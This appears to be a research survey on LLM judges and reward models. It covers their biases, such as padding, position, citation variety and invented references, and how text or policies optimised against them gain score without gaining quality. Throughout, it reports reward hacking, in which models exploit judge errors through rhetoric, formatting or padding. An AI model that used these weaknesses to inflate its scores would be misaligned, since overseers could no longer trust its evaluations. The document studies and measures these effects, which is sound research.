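# Which Text Properties Raise Scores Across LLM Judges, and What Happens When Text Is Optimised Against Them

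## How language models grade text, and what it means for a gain to transfer

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that scores a text or chooses between two texts. People use LLM judges when no simple program can check the work. A program can check the answer to a sum, but an essay or a medical explanation has no single correct wording, and human graders are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

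Public leaderboards now rank chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers, and developers use judges' scores as a reward in training. Judges also grade the reports of research agents (programs that search for sources and write up what they find). *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies them as reviewers of scientific papers. In all of these uses, somebody wants a higher score and can get one without improving the text. Raising the score by exploiting the judge's errors is called reward hacking.

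### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a prompt containing an instruction $I$, a question $Q$ and a response $R$ to grade. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents pointwise judging as $y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R)$, where $y$ is a score, and pairwise judging as $y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R_1, R_2)$, where $y$ is a verdict for one of the two responses. The wording of the instruction affects the result. In their prompts, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Depth and detail are easier to supply in a longer answer, although in the pairwise prompt they also tell the judge to ignore length.

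One of their examples illustrates both formats. The question asks what the central dogma of molecular biology is, which processes it involves and who named it. A plain answer explains that cells copy DNA into RNA and use the RNA to make proteins, lists the two processes (transcription and translation) and credits Francis Crick. A padded answer is identical except that its list also includes a rephrased version of each process, which brings it to four items without adding any facts.

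In a pointwise judgment, the judge receives the question and one answer, writes a short explanation and then gives a rating from 1 to 10. It might give the plain answer a 9 and, in a separate call, find nothing false in the padded answer and give it a 9 too. The scores then don't distinguish the two answers. Such ties are common. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about twenty distinct values, so about 67% of the compared pairs tied.

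In a pairwise judgment, the judge receives both answers and must name the better one or declare a tie. In this example, published by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, chose the padded answer and described it as more detailed. GPT-4 chose the plain one and described the padding as redundant. Across 23 answers padded this way, the padded version won 21 times with GPT-3.5, 21 times with Claude-v1 and twice with GPT-4, so a writer who had tested the padding only on GPT-3.5 would have taken it for an improvement.

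Pairwise judging often distinguishes between answers better than pointwise judging. On 7,000 matched pairs, Landesberg found that switching from pointwise to pairwise judging cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement captured by the judge's choices from 21.1% to 61.2%. But comparing every pair takes many more judgments, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict, so careful evaluators judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only if both verdicts agree.

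A rubric breaks the judgment into parts. It is a list of criteria, often weighted, that the judge checks one by one with a yes or a no. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the checks into one score:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Negative weights mark faults, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. A rubric for the central dogma question might give 5 points for the path from DNA to protein, 3 for describing both processes, 2 for naming Crick, and −2 for repetition. The plain answer then scores 12/12 and the padded one 10/12. Without the repetition criterion, both would get full marks, because a rubric penalises only the faults it lists. The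 medical and science data that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training had only positive weights.

Reward models are closely related to these judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) describe a reward model as typically an LLM that outputs a single score instead of text. It gives no explanation, but this may matter less than it seems to, because a judge's explanation can depend on more than the text being graded. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed the labels on summaries but not the summaries themselves, and the judges' explanations shifted towards the labels.

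Researchers began cataloguing judges' errors almost as soon as they began using them. Zheng and colleagues described position bias and verbosity bias, but their data on whether judges prefer their own answers were inconclusive. When two similar answers swapped places, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges. Ye and colleagues collected twelve biases and tested each by altering one feature of an answer, such as adding an invented book citation, and checking whether the verdict changed. Some of these biases have since weakened. Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of the twelve tests and found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for judges released in 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for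 two older judges. The newer judges also mark padding down. Their reactions to emotional tone and citations have not weakened, however, and automated searches such as that of Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, keep finding biases missing from earlier lists.

### Ways of optimising against a judge

Optimising against a judge means using its scores, or a guess about them, to decide what the text should be. That judge is the training judge, even when no model is being trained. Methods differ in how strongly they optimise for its scores.

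The mildest form of optimisation is a single rewrite. Li and colleagues had a model revise 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each revision had a chosen direction, such as stating the paper's novelty more assertively or giving its reported comparisons more emphasis. They told the model to keep the methods, values and findings as they were. This is a content-preserving rewrite, meaning one that changes wording, order or emphasis but is meant to leave the facts and claims alone. The rewriter has no score to work from and can only guess what reviewers reward.

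In best-of-K selection, a model writes K candidates and the system keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Landesberg gives an example in which four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge would keep the first, while a judge that ties all four leaves the choice to chance, with an expected quality of about 0.74. On 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts drew good answers in general, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) similarly reports that judges of research agents are less accurate when they must find the one verified reference among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they face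 a single pair.

Selecting the candidate with the top score also inflates the measured gain, because that score is partly due to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through a case where a candidate is worse than the current version by an amount $e$, the measurement noise has standard deviation $e$, and the system accepts the candidate only if it measures as better. An accepted candidate measures as better by about $0.53e$ on average, which overstates its true effect by about $1.53e$.

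In repeated revision, the judge gives written feedback as well as scores. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to college application essays. A judge scores the essay and suggests changes, a second copy of the same model makes them, and the judge scores the new version. The cycle runs five times, and each edit can build on features that scored well earlier.

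Prompt optimisation edits the instruction used to produce many texts, rather than a single text. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Swiss law exam questions. A model answers 60 questions under a candidate instruction, and the judge scores the answers. The model then criticises the answers that scored below the baseline and edits the instruction to address the criticism. The version with the best average score on 240 other questions goes into the next round, for six rounds in total. Any preferences of the judge that the final instruction has come to reflect will affect every answer later written under it.

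Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model in training is called the policy, and the judge's scores are its reward. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt, has the judge score them, and compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the policy so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

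A judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount therefore does little harm, because the excess cancels out within the group. A small but steady preference for, say, extra headings does not cancel, and it affects the policy at every step. Training can take a very large number of steps. In the longest runs in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the training judge scored more than a million answers, whereas the essay loop uses a handful of scores per essay.

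### Transfer, and three checks on a gain

A held-out judge takes no part in the optimisation and is used only to check the result. Transfer is the part of a score gain from the training judge that also appears with a held-out judge. In the law exam experiment, Elganayni and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the training judge and raised gpt-oss-120b's average score by 6.5 points out of 100. DeepSeek-V3, the held-out judge, scored the optimised version 3.9 points above its own baseline, so about 60% of the gain transferred. This percentage is rough because a point from one judge may not equal a point from another. For a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, the gain was larger with the held-out judge (7.2 points) than with the training judge (5.5 points).

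A held-out judge can reveal more when it differs more from the training judge, because some errors are specific to one judge and others are shared by many. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of models from three companies and took their unanimous verdict on each criterion. Papers often call the training judge the "proxy" and the stronger held-out judge the "gold" or "reference" judge, though "gold" overstates its reliability. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each response with both judges every 20 training steps and tracks the gap between them. It warns that its gold judge is a stronger model but still not ground truth.

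Human readers provide a separate check. For the essay experiment, Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators with humanities backgrounds, gave them the same rubric as the judge, and made sure nobody read two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5 as both judge and editor, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only rubric item on which both scores kept rising. A fresh copy of the judge, without the history of earlier drafts, gave scores close to the human ones, so in this case a second opinion from the same model would have been enough to expose the problem. That check will not always work, and human readers have weaknesses too, as the experiments with fake references showed.

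A test of fact checks claims against a known solution, a source document or the result of running a program. A general quality score is a poor substitute. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, it graded a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures dropped to 3 of 20. In one case, GPT-4 graded a wrong answer as correct even though it could solve the problem when asked separately.

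A gain that passes the check by a held-out judge may still fail either of the other two. If two judges reward the same irrelevant property, a gain can transfer fully between them while the quality of the text stays the same or falls. Liu and colleagues trained policies whose high scores carried over to other judges and to a public benchmark, although the text had not improved. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training and rated the trained model's answers lower on factual correctness.

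## A model of what transfers: quality, shared error and judge-specific error

A simple model shows how much of a transferred gain can be error. It splits the score that judge $j$ gives a text into three parts:

$$s_j = q + c + u_j$$

Here $q$ is the text's true quality, $c$ is the shared error, and $u_j$ is the judge-specific error of judge $j$. If most judges overrate a confident tone, confident texts have a high $c$. If only one judge overrates bullet points, texts with bullet points have a high $u_j$ for that judge.

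The three parts describe differences between candidate answers to the same prompt, because any excess shared by all the answers cancels out when they are compared. Estimates pooled across prompts can therefore mislead. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 when pooled across prompts but 0.27 within prompts.

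### What selection does to each part

In best-of-K selection with judge 1, the winner is probably better than average, but shared error and judge-specific error have probably raised its score too. How much each of the three contributes depends on how much it varies among the candidates. If the candidates are all about equally good, quality can't explain why one scored highest.

When the three parts are independent and Gaussian (normally distributed), the split is exact. With every part measured from its average,

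$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s_1] = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_c + V_u}\, s_1$$

where $V_q$, $V_c$ and $V_u$ are the variances of the parts. The two errors follow the same rule, each with its own variance on top of the fraction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave this result for a score made of quality and a single noise term.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the variances of quality, shared error and judge-specific error are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that scores have a variance of 1, and the system keeps the best of 16 candidates. The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77 on average, so the training judge scores the chosen candidate 1.77 higher than an average one. Of this gain, 0.88 is quality, 0.53 is shared error and 0.35 is the training judge's own error. A held-out judge has the same shared error, but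 its specific error did not affect the selection and averages zero, so the gain in its score is 0.88 + 0.53 = 1.41.

So 80% of the gain transfers, while only 50% of it is improvement. Other variances separate the two figures further:

| Variances (quality, shared, specific) | Gain with training judge | Gain with held-out judge | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
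| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Both judges' gains are the same in the first two rows, but quality rises less than half as much in the second. In the last row, much less of the gain transfers, but all of the transferred gain is quality. In this model, the held-out judge's gain sets an upper limit on the improvement in quality but no lower limit.

Training against a judge follows the same logic. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive what happens to any score $r'$ when a policy optimises another score $r$ as well as it can, under a penalty $\lambda$ for moving away from the starting model:

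$$\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(r',\ \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\lambda}]}\right)$$

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers to a prompt, and $r'$ can be a held-out judge's score or true quality. If the parts are Gaussian, as in the example, the gains are again in the ratio 1 to 0.8 to 0.5. Otherwise the ratio can change with the strength of optimisation. A small $\lambda$ lets the policy move far, and the exponential then puts nearly all the weight on the few highest-scoring answers. Transfer depends on whether $r'$ is also high for those answers, so agreement between two judges on ordinary answers is a poor guide to transfer under strong optimisation. The formula describes the best possible policy. In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-K selection came close to that limit, while reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO stayed well below it.

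### How many judges a panel is worth

An obvious remedy is to average several judges. Specific errors then partly cancel, but the shared error stays. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, build their analysis on the variance of a panel's mean error. If each of $J$ judges has errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, that variance is

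$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\bigl(1 + (J-1)\rho\bigr)$$

A panel of fully independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/J$. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size, the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Three judges with $\rho = 0.5$ are worth 1.5 independent ones. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above $1/\rho$, which here is 2. The formula comes from survey statistics. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that it gives the ratio of raw error variances only if all judges have equally large errors. Afrin and Shihab use a more general version when the errors differ in size.

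In the worked example, shared error makes up 0.3 of each judge's total error variance of 0.5, so $\rho$ is 0.6 and three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Selecting by the average score of three judges instead of one judge's score raises the gain in quality from 0.88 to 0.95. The overstatement, meaning the part of the score gain that isn't quality, falls from 0.88 to 0.70. Even an unlimited number of such judges would raise the gain in quality only to 0.99, compared with 1.25 for a perfect judge. Adding judges therefore reduces the overstatement more than it improves the quality of the selected text.

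Measurements suggest that real panels are worth only a few independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. The first five judges alone were worth 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Two established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11%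 of the gap between 72.0% and 94%.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check product data for online shops, reports a similar figure, with 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family than across families. However, this panel did beat every individual judge. Both measurements concern labels that are right or wrong. The correlation depends on which texts the judges grade, and may be different for essays or reports.

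### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Disagreement within a panel reflects judge-specific error, so it can't warn of shared error. If every judge has the same specific-error variance $V_u$, the expected spread of scores around the panel's mean is $V_u(J-1)/J$, which doesn't depend on shared error. The judges in the first two rows of the table above would therefore disagree equally, even though shared error is twice as large in the second.

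Afrin and Shihab prove that no cleverer statistic can solve the problem. Take any property $h$ of a text that averages zero across the candidates. Add it to quality and subtract it from the shared error:

$$(q + h) + (c - h) + u_j = q + c + u_j$$

Judges' scores alone cannot separate quality from an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives higher scores to texts with many headings. Headings may make a text better, or they may be worthless and the judges may share an error. The scores would be the same in either case, however many judges there were. Telling the two cases apart takes outside evidence, such as human readers or a check of the facts, or an assumption about how errors behave. A held-out judge can expose the training judge's specific error, but its scores cannot separate quality from shared error either.

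Researchers often treat a stronger judge's score as the true quality and subtract it from the other judges' scores to estimate their errors. This can make those errors look larger or smaller than they are. Random noise in the stronger judge's score enters every estimated error, so it looks like shared error. In a simulation where the panel's true error variance was 0.625, Afrin and Shihab got an estimate of 1.626 after adding noise of variance 1 to the reference score. Using a second reference with independent noise brought the estimate back to 0.623. But if the stronger judge shares the panel's error, the subtraction removes that error from the estimate, and the panel looks more accurate than it is.

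Independent references are also hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that the models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the estimated loss from choosing with a panel was 4.0 with one model as the reference and 7.3 with the other.

### How far search can inflate a score

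Even when the shared error is unknown, theory can limit how much damage a given amount of search does. Afrin and Shihab show that, apart from any constant offset, the expected overstatement of the selected text is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where $v$ measures the spread of the panel's mean error and equals its variance in the Gaussian case. The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among the $K$ candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected largest error grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log K}$. Going from 16 to 256 candidates doubles $\log K$ and raises the bound by only 41%.

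A similar argument limits the regret, which is the difference in quality between the best candidate and the selected one. The selected text scored at least as high as the best candidate, so its error must be larger by at least the regret. The regret therefore can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors. On average, that gap is at most twice the bound on the overstatement. Both limits are loose: in the worked example the overstatement is 0.88 and its bound is 1.67, and across 120 simulated settings the regret never exceeded 12% of its bound.

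The audits on real models fit the model's main prediction. In the first, Afrin and Shihab had two small language models write up to 32 answers per prompt, and panels of one to four reward models chose among them. A separate reward model measured quality. The four-judge panels, drawn from three model families, were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Compared with a single judge, they reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. Regret fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. However, each panel size used a particular set of judges, so the effect of the panel's size can't be separated from the effect of which judges were on it.

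A second audit avoids that problem by testing all 31 possible panels of five reward models, on school maths problems with known answers. With 32 candidates per problem, the five-judge average selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the candidates. This was 2.8 percentage points more than the average single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the five alternatives to a plain average, including taking the lowest score and weighting judges by their error covariance, selected reliably better answers. The language model that wrote the candidates was correct on only 3% of attempts, so the audit provides little evidence about how judges choose between mostly competent answers.

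Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the theory into a guarantee for a particular panel, but this failed in practice. With 80 pairs of answers for estimating the error variance, the safety margin for sampling error was about 0.61, while the variance estimate itself was typically 0.017. All 855 guarantees were no tighter than the range of the scale, and a useful one would have needed around 100,000 pairs. The theory also assumes that the errors behave the same way throughout the search, but a policy in training can drift towards texts on which they behave differently.

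### When more optimisation makes the text worse

In the Gaussian model, choosing from more candidates always raises quality, but experiments in 2022 contradicted this. In the worked example, taking the best of 1,000 candidates instead of 16 increases the training judge's gain from 1.77 to 3.24 and the gain in quality from 0.88 to 1.62.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied how true quality changes as a system optimises harder against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements this required, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a system against a proxy, by best-of-K selection or reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to track the result.

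They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities of a model's outputs have moved from their starting point. For best-of-K selection the divergence is about $\log K - (K-1)/K$, so the best of 16 corresponds to $d \approx 1.35$ and the best of 1,000 to $d \approx 2.43$. The gold score followed two simple curves:

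$$R_{\text{best-of-K}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ the later damage, and both differ between the two methods. The best-of-K curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. A larger policy improved less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

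Their explanation separates two effects. Selecting texts by score partly selects for noise, as in the Gaussian model, so the real gain is smaller than the reported one but never negative. The decline comes from texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. In the three-part model, error and quality are then no longer independent, and the highest-scoring texts combine a large error with low quality.

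The same rise and fall has since appeared in other settings. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on maths problems rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. A correction that marks down unusual candidates removes the fall, which supports the explanation. *Rubric Dropout* reports the same pattern for rubrics. In its medical runs, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-K selection must eventually lower true reward.

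Whether quality falls, stalls or keeps rising depends partly on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors have heavy tails, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even when it stays close to that model in KL divergence. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but future sources of reward may not be.

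Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons were harder to over-optimise, but they found no clean rule for the effect. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later proposed that the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to the smaller of $d$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Under this rule, optimising beyond $d \approx \sqrt{\log M}$ brings no further benefit and risks harm. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. The rule also implies that adding data raises the achievable gain slowly, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase.

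For all of these gold scores, the gold model defines what counts as quality, so score gains from any error it shares with the proxy count as improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this limitation for their own gold scores.

### Early ensembles of reward models

Two studies from 2023 tested whether combining reward models would prevent the decline, and they reached different conclusions. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five proxies. They used the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

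With up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, selecting by the ensemble's lowest score or with a penalty for disagreement showed no over-optimisation. Selecting by the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which significantly reduced performance.

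The five proxies differed only in their random seeds, and a gold model again defined quality. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data instead and varied how much the reward models had in common. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. But on texts that one model had picked as the best of several, that model gave the highest scores, models from the same pretraining run gave lower ones, and models from other runs gave the lowest. So part of the error that looks shared when all the models come from one pretraining run is specific to that run.

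More varied ensembles accordingly worked better. In one summarisation test, an ensemble whose members came from five different pretraining runs produced summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one run and 85.3% for a single reward model. But some errors were common to every member. During training for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Summaries trained for overall quality doubled in length, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

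Monteiro Paes and colleagues later gave a mathematical account of this. As an ensemble grows, the result of optimising against it converges to the result of optimising against its members' average score. If that average is unbiased, the result approaches what the true reward would produce, but if the members share a bias, adding more members only makes the result reflect that bias more closely.

Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with two held-out judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and the other was PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data. They found more reward hacking when PaLM 2 was the judge, with the policies' win rates falling as training moved them further from the starting model.

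## Citations and signs of authority

Citations are a good test of whether judges are rewarding quality or sharing an error, because readers can check part of what a citation adds. They can find out whether the cited paper exists and whether it supports the claim. But "citations" can mean four different properties of a text, and judges respond differently to each.

*Citation count* is the number of citations in a text, and *source variety* is how widely they are spread across different sources. *Validity* is whether the cited sources exist, support the claims attached to them, and still apply. An *appeal to authority* uses the credibility of a source or expert to support the text, whether or not there is evidence behind it. Examples are an invented reference, a note to the judge that an expert wrote the answer, and a bare phrase such as "studies show", which Lai and colleagues include in their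 definition of authority bias.

The number, variety and validity of an answer's citations are separate properties. Eight citations may all be valid but refer to the same good survey article, or they may refer to eight different papers that were all invented.

### Source variety and citation count

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of citation count and variety. It uses two collections of paired answers to scientific questions, with a human verdict on each pair. For the 12,249 pairs from SciArena, 102 researchers judged answers from 23 models. The 169 pairs from ResearchQA all compare the same two models, and PhD-level annotators gave the verdicts. In both collections, the annotators could open the cited sources.

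Hou and colleagues showed the same pairs, in both orders, to four LLM judges that had no access to the sources. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B are general-purpose models, while Skywork-Critic 70B was trained specifically to judge answers. The researchers prompted the judges to assess relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations.

To measure variety, they used Shannon entropy:

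$$C_D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of distinct sources and $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source $i$. A text with eight citations has a variety of 0 if they all go to one source, 2 if they are split evenly among four sources, and 3 if each goes to a different source.

Comparing win rates directly would mislead, because longer answers have more room for citations and a better model may cite more widely as well as write better. Hou and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates several influences on a verdict at once:

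$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{A wins}) = X\beta + Zu$$

$X$ contains the differences between answers A and B in variety, count, length and content that the other answer lacks, and $\beta$ contains the effects of those differences. The term $Zu$ allows for variation between groups. On SciArena, the groupings include the models that wrote the answers, the question's subject and its type. For the LLM judges, the regression also controls for the order of the answers.

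The table gives the change in A's probability of winning, in percentage points, when A's lead over B in one property grows by one standard deviation and the other properties stay the same. Effects marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Judge | SciArena: variety | SciArena: count | ResearchQA: variety | ResearchQA: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +1.8 | −3.5 | +11.7 | −6.5 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +7.8 | +0.7 (n.s.) |
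| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +8.8 | +1.5 (n.s.) |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +4.4 (n.s.) | −0.7 (n.s.) |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | +0.3 (n.s.) | −2.3 (n.s.) |

On SciArena, all four judges favoured answers with more varied sources. If two answers were otherwise equal, one standard deviation more variety would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to between 55% and 57.5%. The human researchers also favoured variety, but the effect was a quarter to a third as large, and its 95% interval (0.1 to 3.5 points) barely excludes zero. If human preference is the standard of quality, most of the judges' reward for variety on SciArena is an error they share.

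The judges did not share a preference on citation count. Skywork strongly favoured answers with fewer citations, Llama did so slightly, and Gemma and Qwen showed no reliable preference. Because the regression holds the variety of sources constant, a higher count largely means citing the same sources more often, which the human researchers also disliked.

On ResearchQA, humans favour variety more strongly than any LLM judge does, so the judges no longer seem to over-reward it. Only Llama and Gemma show a significant effect. Qwen's estimate is similar in size to its SciArena estimate but less certain, as expected with 169 pairs. The small sample can't fully explain Skywork's result, because its interval on ResearchQA (−2.9 to 3.5) lies entirely below its interval on SciArena (4.6 to 9.5). The results might also differ because ResearchQA answers come from only two models and commonly use numbered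 references, or because one standard deviation corresponds to a different number of sources in each collection.

In texts with numbered references, a citation number sometimes has no entry in the reference list, or an entry is never cited. Human annotators penalised these mismatches by 10.1 points per standard deviation, while none of the four judges showed a significant effect. A judge could find the mismatches by comparing the text with its reference list, so lack of access to the sources doesn't explain this result.

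Human preferences about citation count also vary between datasets. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Search Arena* that users of search-enabled chatbots tended to favour answers with more citations. Their votes correlated positively with the number of citations that supported the attached claims, and also with the number that were irrelevant to them. Part of the disagreement with Hou and colleagues may be statistical, because if an analysis doesn't hold the variety of sources constant, a preference for more sources will look like a preference for more citations. The voters also differed, since the SciArena verdicts came from researchers.

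### Associations and edits

The regressions show that answers with more varied sources win more often, but not that adding sources to an answer would make it win. An answer that draws on eight papers may explain disagreements in the field that an answer drawing on one paper misses, and a judge could reward that explanation regardless of the references. The controls for length in characters and amount of unique content reduce this problem but can't remove it, because they only roughly measure what an answer says and don't measure whether it is right. Hou and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

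An edit to a single text is stronger evidence. In the three-part model, an edit that turns text $x$ into $x'$ and leaves its quality unchanged can alter the score only through shared error and judge-specific error:

$$s_j(x') - s_j(x) = \Delta c + \Delta u_j$$

When two different texts are compared, part of the difference in their scores comes from a difference in quality, and the size of that part is unknown. Comparing a text with an edited copy of itself avoids this problem only if the edit doesn't change the quality. If the edit makes the text worse, a fair judge should lower the score.

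Associations still matter for training because, as Hou and colleagues point out, a model trained on preference data can learn to rely on a property even if that property didn't cause the preferences. For example, a reward model trained on SciArena verdicts could learn to reward varied references for their own sake.

Hou and colleagues also ran four experiments in which they damaged the reference list of one randomly chosen answer in each ResearchQA pair, leaving the answer's text and citation numbers unchanged. They changed the publication years to future years in the first experiment and to wrong past years in the second. In the third, they shuffled the words within each title, and in the fourth, they swapped the web addresses among the references so that each title pointed to another paper.

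The first three edits lowered every judge's preference for the damaged answer, by between 5.9 and 20.1 points. When a judge had preferred an answer in both presentation orders, shuffling the titles reversed at least one of the two verdicts in 36% to 46% of cases, and wrong past years did so in 37% to 67%. Unlike the earlier evidence, these results show that reference lists have a causal effect on judges' verdicts.

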